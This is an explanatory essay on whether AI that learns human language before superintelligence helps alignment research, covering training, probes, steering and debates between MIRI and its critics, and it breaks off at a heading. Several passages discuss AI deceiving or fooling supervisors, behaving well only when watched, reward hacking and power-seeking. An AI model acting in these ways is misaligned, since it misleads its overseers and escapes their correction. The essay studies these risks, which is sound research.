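# Why AI that speaks human language before it is superintelligent may help safety research

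## The background: language models, concepts and takeoff

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on a huge amount of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models.

By the early 2020s the best of these models were fluent, meaning they could understand and produce ordinary human language on most subjects. They could explain a joke, summarise a contract or take either side of an argument about tax, but they were unreliable at long calculations and could not run a research project. Nobody planned for AI to develop in that order. Some of the people who had worried longest about advanced AI had expected that a machine that could really understand English would appear only shortly before one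 far cleverer than any human.

AI safety is the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. People who work in it are interested in AI learning human language before it is superintelligent, because they can now talk to AI systems before the ones they most fear exist.

### How a language model is made

Training starts with text: web pages, books, computer code, forum quarrels, a good part of what people have ever put into digital form. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a half-trained network might give "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over "a", "located" and thousands of other candidates. The real text continues with "Paris", so the training program works out a penalty:

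loss = −log(probability the network gave to the token that really came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1. The program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the penalty, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining.

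Nobody programs in a definition of "capital" or "lie". Whatever the network learns about these concepts, it learns because doing so lowered the penalty. Many kinds of knowledge lower it. A network predicts the next line of an arithmetic exercise better if it can add, and the next line of a family argument better if it keeps track of who is angry with whom.

A freshly pretrained network is not yet much use to talk to, because all it does is continue text. Give it a question and it may produce four more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. So developers train it to be an assistant. People write examples of good replies, and the network practises on those by the same next-token method. After that comes a round of comparisons. The model generates two replies to the same request, a person picks the better one (some developers have another AI do the picking), and developers train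 a separate network, the reward model, to predict the picks. A common formula for this is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the reward model gives a reply. If reply A scores two points more than reply B, the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. They usually build the reward model out of a pretrained language model too, which means that it can draw from the start on whatever pretraining left there about politeness, medicine or honesty.

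Raising those scores is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes rather than giving it examples to imitate. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and training makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model to get much of its ability this way.

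The simplest checker used in reinforcement learning on tasks looks only at the result, so the reward doesn't favour the steps a person would have taken, or even steps a person could read. Pretraining pulls a model towards the way people write, while reinforcement learning pulls it towards whatever works. These are often the same, because much human writing is about how to get things right, but they can differ.

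### The terms

Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers. Each layer updates that list based on the earlier tokens, so by the middle layers the list for "bridge" in "the river rose and took the bridge" is quite different from the list for "bridge" in "after dinner they played bridge". A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for something, whether a word, a fact or a trait. We can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that moving in a particular direction through that space corresponds to more of some property, such as formality.

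A human-like concept is an internal category of the system that picks out roughly the same things as a human word, such as "bridge" or "dishonest". Even if the category matches the word on every example anyone has tried, it might differ on stranger ones.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a concept off a network's representations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a statement is false. The researcher runs a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones through the model, records the representation h of each, and fits a simple formula to the recordings:

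P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. If the formula also sorts new sentences correctly, then the model's numbers contain information that separates true from false. A probe alone can't show whether the model uses that information when it writes. The probe may also be detecting something that only tends to accompany falsehood in the chosen sentences, such as the word "not".

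Steering means changing a model's behaviour. To make a model write more formally, a user can ask it to, or a developer can train it further on formal letters. A researcher can also change its internal representations directly. To do this, the researcher averages the representations of many formal passages, subtracts the average for casual ones, and adds the difference v to the model's representations while it writes, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the change. If α is too small, there is no visible effect, and if it is too large, the model usually produces gibberish.

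A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can use the steps it has already written to work out the next ones. People can also read and check these steps. If the model writes 408 straight away, any steps it took happened in its internal numbers, which people can't simply read. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

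The last two terms are about systems that do not exist yet. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess engine can beat any grandmaster, but it doesn't qualify because it only plays chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead over humans in chemistry, law, military planning, persuasion and the design of further AI.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it, possibly by improving itself. For example, thousands of copies of an AI that can do a good AI researcher's job might design a better successor, copies of that successor might design the next one, and so on. Takeoff could be over within a year if each round takes two weeks, but it could take decades if each round has to wait for new chip factories and slow experiments.

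The idea of a fast takeoff has had an outsized influence on the safety debate. Agar and Vilaca, writing about catastrophic risk from AI, trace it through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an "intelligence explosion" that carries an AI from human-level ability to superintelligence, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who explores scenarios in which a single entity gains control of the Earth in days. How much anyone can learn from human-level systems depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, because a takeoff of a few days would leave no time to study them before they became superintelligent.

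### The order people expected

Before language models, many researchers expected language to be among the last problems AI would solve. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) reports the suspicion that understanding natural language is "AI-complete", meaning that solving it is roughly equivalent to building human-level AI. This suspicion was reasonable because a conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that matches a competent speaker needs most of the speaker's other abilities too. Alan Turing relied on similar reasoning in 1950 when he proposed conversation as the test of whether a machine can think.

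Computer scientists took the "complete" in "AI-complete" from complexity theory, where researchers prove that a problem is complete by showing how a solution to it would yield solutions to a whole class of others. Nobody had done anything like that for language, and there was no known method for turning a machine with perfect English into one that proves theorems. So "AI-complete" meant little more than that language seemed very hard, as did the other problems in AI.

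It also conflated two predictions: that people won't solve language until they are about to solve everything else, and that a solution to language would be easy to convert into a solution to the rest. A person could believe either without the other. Developers did eventually build strong mathematical systems on top of language models, which is some support for the second prediction. But this took years of further work, during which language models were fluent but poor at mathematics.

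Eliezer Yudkowsky held a strong version of the view that language would come late in AI development. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of superintelligence. He has long argued that people overestimate the gap between a dull person and Einstein, which is small on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice. If so, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range is already close to the top, and there is no reason for it to stop there.

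The clearest sign of what this implied for language is a comment under *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The post, by a mathematics graduate student writing as multifoliaterose, complained that Yudkowsky's grander claims were putting clever people off the subject of human extinction. One sceptical reader commented that it seemed reasonable to expect a machine that could some day tell foreground from background, or understand a sentence in English, but that a superintelligence in control of the Earth's destiny was on a completely different scale.

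Another commenter replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", much as Einstein was only a little cleverer than George W. Bush. The commenter compared the sceptic to somebody sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing a legal game of chess but not one beating several grandmasters at once. That advance in chess had taken a few decades, and the commenter thought the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would probably not take that long either. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and resolved to remember the line.

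The claim met an objection almost at once. A few decades earlier, someone could have said just as confidently that controlling the Earth is only modestly harder than playing good chess, and that turned out to be almost certainly false. Defenders replied that "understanding" implies much more than "playing", because a program can play chess without any general intelligence but can't understand English without some.

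If "understanding" already includes general intelligence, as that defence assumes, the line is close to true by definition and predicts nothing about a program that chats, translates and explains jokes. As an ordinary forecast about such programs, it predicted that superintelligence would follow soon after them, but the first fluent models were released and superseded without a superintelligence appearing.

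Still, applause for a good line in a comment thread is weak evidence of a considered forecast. The line compares difficulties but gives no dates, and it doesn't address how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. The commenter's only guess about timing was that the step would probably take less time than chess had. Opinions on timing also varied, even among sympathetic readers. In the same discussion of *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one commenter who found most of Yudkowsky's claims obviously true could not accept that general AI was only decades away rather than a century or two.

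The subject came up again in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that the model's grasp of ordinary instructions should make MIRI more hopeful about telling an AI what people value. Barnett also suggested, as a guess, that MIRI may have thought this task so hard because its people expected language understanding to arrive only just before general AI, too late to be useful. MIRI's side disputes the larger argument, mainly by arguing that an AI can know what people want without caring about it.

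There is less to dispute about the timing. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI has said that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted language ability at the level of GPT-3 (2020) or GPT-4 so early, for example before AI could match humans in general scientific ability. He accepted that this had changed some of their models of how AI develops. His admission does not confirm Barnett's conjecture, however, because people can be wrong about when a capability will arrive without ever having counted on it for help.

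So there is a period between the first fluent systems and superintelligence when researchers can question, probe and steer machines that speak human language and whose mistakes people can still survive. The 2010 line left almost no room for such a period. Does having one help researchers make the later machines safe?

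## The case for early fluency as a help to safety research

Making a powerful AI safe is difficult partly because the AI has to understand people fairly well before it can do what they want, and an AI that understands people that well might already be dangerous. If language had been the last problem solved before superintelligence, the first machine able to understand the instruction "don't do anything we'd regret" would also have been able to ignore it and get away with it.

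Early fluency looks like a way out. Its advocates rarely spell out the whole argument, but it has four premises:

1. Timing: AI systems become fluent well before they can do harm that people could not survive or undo.
2. Concepts: a system that learns from human text acquires human-like concepts.
3. Access: people can read those concepts, discuss them with the system and steer by them.
4. Transfer: what researchers learn this way still holds for later, more capable systems.

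If all four are true, the study period is valuable because researchers can learn how such systems go wrong, and practise correcting them, while mistakes still do little harm.

Some of the premises can be true while others are false. A model might have a good concept of dishonesty that nobody can find or rely on. If nothing transfers, the study period still helps developers make better-behaved products, but they learn little about superintelligence from it. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four. That figure understates the argument's value a little, since each premise can be partly true and findings that partly transfer are still useful.

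### A laboratory for alignment

Alignment is the work of getting an AI's aims and behaviour to match what people want. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, complained that few researchers were working on it directly. Most studied narrow systems or isolated sub-problems, or wrote theory. That was reasonable when nobody had a capable general-purpose AI to study, but Askell and colleagues thought large language models had changed this.

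"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" calls an assistant aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A fluent assistant makes a good laboratory because people can ask it for anything, so it can fail in many ways, including some that would never show up in a narrower system.

Their first experiment needed no training. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and a well-behaved assistant. They put this text before each user's request and let the model continue. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on tests of harmlessness. Presumably a character who is careful and considerate throughout the examples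 wouldn't help someone build a bomb, and the models had learned enough about people in pretraining to continue the character that way after reading a few pages.

The team then trained a model to behave as if it had read the conversations even when it hadn't. If C is the text of the conversations, P(x | C) is the probability that the original model gives a continuation x after reading them, and Q(x) is the probability that the new model gives x without them, the training penalty is

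loss = Σ P(x | C) · log( P(x | C) / Q(x) )

summed over possible continuations. The penalty reaches zero when the two models agree on everything. For large models the good behaviour cost almost nothing in ability. Small ones got worse at programming with the conversations in front of them, probably because the extra text confused them.

Existing human text also contains a lot of information about people's preferences. Researchers first trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as vandalism, then trained it on a small set of comparisons. The earlier training helped large models learn noticeably more from just 500 or 5,000 comparisons.

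In the comments on a LessWrong linkpost for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, one reader took the results as evidence that stronger AIs have better internal models of human values, and that a few well-chosen training updates can "wire up" those models to what the AI does. Another replied that Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, would have confidently predicted the same results. The first reader accepted that and called the evidence somewhat weak. That seems right, because the experiments support the premise about concepts, which pessimists mostly grant, but provide little evidence about transfer.

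Askell and colleagues shared the worry that aligning extremely capable AIs will be a different kind of problem, but thought the best way to study it was to start with an aligned system at the current level of ability. If they succeeded in building one, they could examine how its alignment scaled and try to break it. If they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for caution. They therefore expected the research to be useful either way, which is a weaker and safer claim than saying that today's solutions will work on tomorrow's systems.

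They also doubted that prompting would achieve very much. A model might copy an honest-seeming manner from its training text and, for example, imply that it could book a flight when it couldn't. And a method that works on a text predictor might stop working once developers retrain the predictor by reinforcement learning, as they have since done on a large scale. Still, an Anthropic employee wrote in *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* that the wider research on helpful, honest and harmless models was, unexpectedly, "going pretty well".

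### Why a reader is easier to align than a game player

The case for language models looks stronger when they are compared with the kind of AI many researchers had expected. Leike (2022) recalled in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that, a few years earlier, the likely path to general AI had been to train agents from scratch, by reinforcement learning, in a wide range of games and simulated worlds. Such agents would pursue simple goals, like surviving or winning, and wouldn't know much about human values, so aligning them would have taken a great deal of work.

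The optimism of Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, rests on the premises about concepts and access, along with a more modest version of transfer. He wants to align one system that is good enough to make more progress on alignment than humans can, and then have it help align the next. He also expects people to find research easier to check than to produce. Under this plan, today's findings need to hold only for the next system, not for a superintelligence, but the risk of failure accumulates. If each new generation had a 95% chance of preserving what mattered, ten generations would preserve it only about 60% of the time. Leike's safeguard is to require new evidence that each system is aligned, however well the previous one behaved.

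In a 2023 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, Leike said researchers can do things to a model that they could never do to a human suspect: look inside it, alter its internals, erase its memory and check whether it tells the same story in different situations. He worried that a model that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to would look exactly alike whenever someone was watching. He also thought that training on human judgements would stop working once models did things that humans couldn't judge.

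Readers of the LessWrong linkpost for *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach* debated what pretraining supplies. One agreed that the shift from game-playing agents to text was good news, but argued that pretraining clearly doesn't teach a model all human values, since developers still need to train it further. Another answered that the model may well have the values but play many characters haphazardly, and that later training selects a few of those characters and makes them stable. On the second account, a lot depends on how gentle the later training is.

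Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that pretraining might well give a model "a large suite of human-like concepts". One of them could be "do what my supervisor is hoping I'll do", in the ordinary sense of the phrase. If so, a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to get the model to act on that concept. But such a model would also have the concept "fool my supervisor into thinking I did well", and careless training would reward both. Karnofsky hoped the model would end up acting on the first, because deceiving a supervisor is hard when somebody audits the work, at least for an AI of roughly human ability, and because deception might conflict with other habits the model had learned.

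He thought danger was likely by default, but that luck could be enough to avoid it. Part of the luck was that the best models of the time had been through a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would get worse as models got more training that rewards outcomes regardless of the steps, and it did. His argument about concepts still stands, but the training that follows pretraining is no longer "a small amount".

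Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human comparisons, put more weight on timing. In a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, he revisited some of Yudkowsky's older objections to safety proposals. One concerned asking an AI to list the effects of its plans. Suppose there are two ways to get your grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. Unless the AI knows that music matters to people, it may not mention the collection. If it is told to report every change, the list will never end.

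Christiano replied that GPT-3 already understood enough of what people care about to act as the filter. He expected AI systems that imitate people imperfectly, do useful work and broadly share their common-sense views about what one ought to do. He thought it quite plausible that these would arrive significantly before any system powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end, such as an AI that acts like a decent colleague to get more access. Soares accepted the point about the grandmother but did not think it addressed the hard part of the problem.

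Christiano also argued that the pessimists weren't letting the evidence count. They predict that powerful AI will make plans whose consequences it can't explain to people. If existing AIs can mostly explain the consequences they understand, that has to be evidence against the prediction, and it can be weak evidence only if the pessimists had been fairly confident all along that systems at this stage would be able to. The rule is

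new odds = old odds × P(observation | pessimistic view) / P(observation | rival view)

Suppose there was a 70% chance that early language models could explain simple plans if the pessimistic view was true, and a 95% chance if the rival view was true. Someone who began at even odds and then saw models explain such plans should lower their probability for the pessimistic view to about 42%. That shift is real but doesn't settle the question, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would count in favor of the pessimistic view because it can't explain its plans. The size of the shift should depend on what each side would have predicted beforehand, and they had written little of that down.

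A 2026 LessWrong post comes closest to stating the whole argument. It lists ways in which AI developers got lucky. According to the post, language models speak, and absorb human knowledge and values, long before they are capable of a takeover. People can talk to the models while aligning them and ask them to help. The models also need enormous computing power, which limits the number of developers and slows them down, leaving more time for study than if one clever algorithm were enough. The post does not argue separately for transfer.

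The post's most specific suggestion is to ask a model during training whether the process is giving it bad drives. Pretraining gives the model language and an understanding of values before strong drives develop, so there may be an interval when it can report a bad drive that isn't yet deeply rooted. This needs some luck with timing, because there is nothing to report if the question comes too early, and a drive that has grown strong enough may shape the answer. One reader of the post raised the more basic problem that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that older, hand-written AI programs would have been much easier to analyse. Being able to talk to a system partly makes up for this opacity.

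### A value function that answers questions

The best-known worry about giving orders to an AI is that it will do what you said and not what you meant. In an essay by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. You could add that she must be alive, and then that she mustn't have terrible burns, but the list of things you care about is very long, and anything you leave out gives the genie another way to ruin the wish.

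Formally, an agent picks the action a that maximizes V(outcome of a), where V scores how good each outcome is. Nobody could write down V. MIRI's researchers called this the value identification problem and treated it as one of the serious difficulties in alignment.

Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the problem of specifying human values. When someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good or bad, the model's answer is usually about as reasonable as an ordinary person's. Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because a superintelligence might understand them and yet lie about them or say nothing, which would make its knowledge useless to anyone else. GPT-4 gives its verdicts openly, in a form that people can read and could in principle connect to another system. This works even if GPT-4 doesn't care about the verdicts.

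Barnett's argument depends mainly on the judge existing before the powerful agent that will use it, and on the judge answering in words people can understand. Barnett agreed that getting an AI to care about the right function is a separate problem, and that MIRI had always said so. But Barnett claimed that MIRI had presented both problems as hard, and that specifying the function now looked easier.

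*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) extends this argument. In much of the early literature, researchers assumed that a machine would accept only code or mathematical symbols, so the problem was how to express human wishes in those. Now that machines understand ordinary, fuzzy language, in the best case alignment might come about "essentially by accident" when developers train a model to follow instructions and then ask it to be aligned.

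However, a sensible judge isn't necessarily a safe target for an agent to optimise. Suppose the judge's score for an outcome is its true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and an agent picks the highest-scoring option from a set of equally good ones. With ten options, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.5σ on average. With a thousand it will be too high by 3.2σ, and with a million by 4.9σ. The harder the agent searches, the more it selects for the judge's mistakes, so a judge that is good enough to compare five plans may not be good enough for an agent that compares five billion. That may be a reason to demand better than human-level moral judgement, although Barnett thought this unreasonable and was right that the older essays hadn't demanded it.

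### Two arguments from philosophy

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks that alignment is impossible without language, which the argument so far has treated as a convenience that happened to arrive early. He starts from what economists call principal-agent problems, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. For example, a driver takes a car to a mechanic, who recommends several new parts. The mechanic may want to run up the bill, but can do so only because the driver can't tell which parts the car needs.

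In the standard economic model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made the agent do exactly what the principal wanted, even if their interests conflicted. Shared interests alone are not enough. Suppose one player picks a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it. They want the same thing, but they will usually lose if they can't communicate. LaCroix concludes that principal-agent problems, including AI alignment, are mainly about missing information. Robust alignment therefore needs language, because only language, whose parts combine without limit, can convey complicated information in any degree of detail.

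An AI that speaks human language can ask people what their goals are, which is quicker than working them out from behaviour. Researchers have built systems that infer someone's goals from behaviour, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. A man who walks past the bakery every morning may dislike bread, be on a diet or be late for work.

The step from economics is the weakest part of the argument. The perfect contract works because the principal can enforce it, and knowing everything about a superintelligence would not by itself let anyone do that. LaCroix acknowledges that the model is an idealisation. Language also conveys only what the speaker chooses to say, so a dishonest agent can withhold information while it keeps talking. LaCroix claims that language is necessary, but says explicitly that it isn't sufficient.

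LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the later version of the paper, denies that present language models give any grounds for hope. LaCroix argues that they aren't really fluent, because they learn the form of language without its meaning, and people project the meaning onto their output. But LaCroix also allows that a merely functional grasp of language would be enough to solve some of the problems that missing information causes. By that standard the denial looks weak. If a model asks which of two colleagues called Tom you meant and then writes to the right one, it has obtained the missing information, whether or not it understands meaning. And if LaCroix is right that language is necessary for alignment, it matters even more when AI becomes fluent. LaCroix remarks that if language is AI-complete, alignment may be impossible for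 sufficiently complex systems, which is the catch-22 again.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, defends a more hopeful view. A language agent is a program built around a language model, with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans. The paper's main example is a 2023 experiment in which researchers filled a simulated town, Smallville, with such agents. Each agent had a short biography and a running record of what it observed, and the program fed the important entries to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the neighbours for their votes. Anyone who read the files could see what Sam was trying to do and guess what Sam would do next, using the same everyday reasoning we use to predict each other, which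 philosophers call folk psychology.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with agents that learn from a numerical reward. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course stopped racing and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. A language agent that reads "put the red brick on the blue one" or "try to win the race" has no reason to do either. Another agent, which learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when it had far more than it needed, whereas a language model can tell that the extra keys are useless.

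They then estimate how much safer this makes us. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the probability of each step by which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can pursue complex long-term plans with a wide range of goals) could escape human control. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
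|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 1.9% | about 0.05% |

The multiplication is correct, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the reductions to illustrate phrases like "very substantially" rather than measuring them. The table mostly shows how quickly several moderate improvements compound if you accept all of them.

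The obvious weak point in such an agent is its language model, which might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its text is driving an agent, and that its only long-term memory is a file that people can read. This reply fit the systems of 2023, which wrapped a program around a general-purpose model. It is much weaker for a model that developers have trained to act as an agent, because that model has ample opportunity to learn what its text does.

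They concede that a language agent might do harm in an unfamiliar situation. They imagine one in charge of a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with its owners, that discovers an unknown and intelligent form of life that the mining is harming. The agent might carry on mining, but they add that a human might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons. They also admit that if language agents turn out to be worse at some tasks than agents that learn from rewards, developers will have an incentive to build the latter.

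### What would make each premise false

The premise about timing has held so far, but it could still fail if the study period ends before researchers have learned what they need. Leike's plan is especially vulnerable to this. One commenter on his essay expected AIs that can do alignment research themselves, rather than assist with it, to arrive so close to the end of that period that nobody should count on them. As of 2026, Leike thought there was still some time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

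The premise about concepts would fail if a model's categories matched ours on ordinary examples but diverged on the strange ones that a powerful system would meet or create. It would also fail in practice if a model used our concepts to predict and describe people but made its own decisions using different ones. Such a model would pass any test that only asked it questions about ethics.

Access doesn't help if what a model tells people, and what they can find inside it, differ from what drives its behaviour. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively because deception earns higher rewards, and could form goals that conflict with human interests. Fluency would make this worse, because a system that has read much of what people have written about lying might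 be able to talk its way out of an investigation, which a chess engine can't do.

Findings about today's language models may not transfer to a superintelligence, for several reasons. Developers may switch to a different kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 2*, by Steven Byrnes, predicts a shift to systems that work more like brains. Developers may also keep building language models but train them until human-like concepts no longer govern what they do. Even if the models stay much the same, people may become unable to keep up with them, and methods that depend on a human checking the answer would then stop working. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but still regards alignment as unsolved. Nobody can test transfer to a superintelligence before one exists, but researchers can check whether what they found in one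 model still holds in its successor.

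## The case that knowing human concepts is not the hard part

The people most pessimistic about alignment mostly accept an AI can have human-like concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who argued MIRI's side in these debates, expected any superintelligence to understand very well what people value, but they doubt it would care. If they are right, a language model that gives sensible answers about right and wrong has solved a problem they never thought was the main one.

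### Knowing and caring

A good con man knows what his victim wants, and he would do well on a questionnaire about her wishes. He knows that she misses her late husband and would like someone to talk to, and he uses that knowledge to get her savings.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI can have the same gap between what it can predict and what it prefers. In 2023, responding to Barnett's argument about GPT-4, he wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality, including which answers a person would give a thumbs-up. He thinks that, in theory, giving an AI accurate beliefs is straightforward but shaping its preferences is hard.

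Training on results corrects an AI's false beliefs, but nothing equivalent corrects its preferences. An AI that thinks a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, when it can carry only 20, will make predictions that fail, and training on those results will push it towards the right figure. By contrast, an AI that wants to help people and one that wants their approval will behave identically as long as helping is the best way to get approval. The second AI has made no mistake for results to correct, since it wants approval and is getting it.

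The difference follows from the rule for updating odds, which multiplies the old odds by a fraction, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If each test result is three times as likely when the bridge's limit is 20 tonnes as it is under the rival hypothesis, ten tests multiply the odds on 20 tonnes by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now consider the hypotheses "this AI wants to help" and "this AI wants approval". If both motives produce the rewarded behaviour every time, the fraction is 1, and even a million examples leave the odds unchanged. If people sometimes reward an answer that only looks good, the fraction falls below 1 and training favours the wrong motive.

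Developers can counter this by choosing situations where the two motives lead to different behaviour. That works only where people can tell which behaviour is good, and developers can't safely include the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take control and get away with it.

Long before GPT-4, MIRI had pointed out that an agent can understand what it was made to do without caring about it. In one of its research agendas, MIRI observed that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for don't then decide that contraception is abhorrent.

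In the burning-building story, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the genie doesn't take instructions in English, and readers have interpreted the story as a claim that AI would be bad at understanding people. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky called that a misrepresentation and said the story is about how much information has to get into an AI's goals, regardless of what the AI can predict. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has said that a machine with excellent English would still need the right content in its goals. That is true, but a machine you can talk to gives you a much better way to describe that content.

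MIRI's critics reasonably asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have any. Nobody in the 2023 discussion offered a test that would settle this, but one commenter sympathetic to MIRI gave a version of the argument that doesn't need one. Even if current models do care about our preferences in some sense, the commenter argued, the important question is whether a powerful AI would care robustly. It would need to have no competing aims, extend its concern correctly to new situations, and keep that concern through much more optimisation. Talking to GPT-4 tells us little about whether a powerful AI would meet these conditions.

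### Bensinger's challenge

In the same 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", meaning it made success seem much less likely, because deep learning is so opaque. But he said it would be "a small update in favor" if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, because developers might find a way to make human sentences an inextricable part of how that AI thinks. He added that this would take some cleverness.

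One reader objected to the word "opaque" because developers can read and change every number in a network. Another replied that access to the numbers isn't the same as understanding how they produce an answer, and this seems right. Nobody can identify a motive just by reading billions of weights, though having access to them makes it possible to look for one.

Yudkowsky gave the models almost no credit for their common sense about ethics, because he thought no sane plan would put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give an AI concepts such as corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and low impact, and he said these weren't in the training text because humans don't have those values. A critic answered that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "make sure you keep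 doing what these people say". The critic has a point about the concept, but examples of the behaviour are scarcer, since few people in history have had overwhelming power and let much weaker people overrule them.

Bensinger asked the optimists exactly how AI that is really good with language would better position humanity to control superintelligence if superintelligence were eight years away. If they couldn't explain that, he asked what other useful ability we should now expect to arrive in time.

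The first answer was to use text as a bottleneck. Developers could build a system whose reasoning has to pass through written sentences that a person can read. Because language can express so much, the critic who proposed this expected such systems to match or beat the alternatives, so developers wouldn't have to give up much ability for safety.

Bensinger asked whether the idea solved a major part of the problem or only opened a research direction with some chance of being slightly useful. He didn't call it worthless, and MIRI had explored something similar in its own Visible Thoughts Project. He thought the main difficulty was reliably aiming a superintelligence at any specific goal, and that choosing the right goal was a smaller further step. By reading a system's thoughts, researchers might learn that they had aimed it badly, but they would still need to find out how to aim it.

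This argument seems to me right that the hard part is getting a system to pursue what people want, but I think it undervalues how much language helps with that. Engineers who can see the results of their attempts to direct a system usually learn to direct it better. The more serious doubt is whether what the system writes would continue to show what it is really doing.

The second answer was that a language model might reduce how much information you need to get into the AI. Human values are complicated, so writing them out from scratch would take an enormous number of bits. But if a language model already has the concept of what is good, a short pointer to it might be enough, such as code that queries GPT about what is good. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

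MIRI's side replied that "Dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Phoning a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano wouldn't help either.

Several people thought the analogy was bad because a human on the phone is slower and less intelligent than the superintelligence, doesn't know the background to the decision, and couldn't take it all in anyway. A language model built into the system has none of these handicaps, because it would be as intelligent as the rest of the system and have direct access to its picture of the world and its train of thought.

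That deals with the friend's competence, but it doesn't explain why the caller would take the advice. A short pointer has the same problem. "What is good" may take 20 bits to pick out, but "what my supervisor will approve of" takes about as many, and training could settle on either. A friend who shares your train of thought may also come to share your excuses.

### Chimpanzees and monkeys

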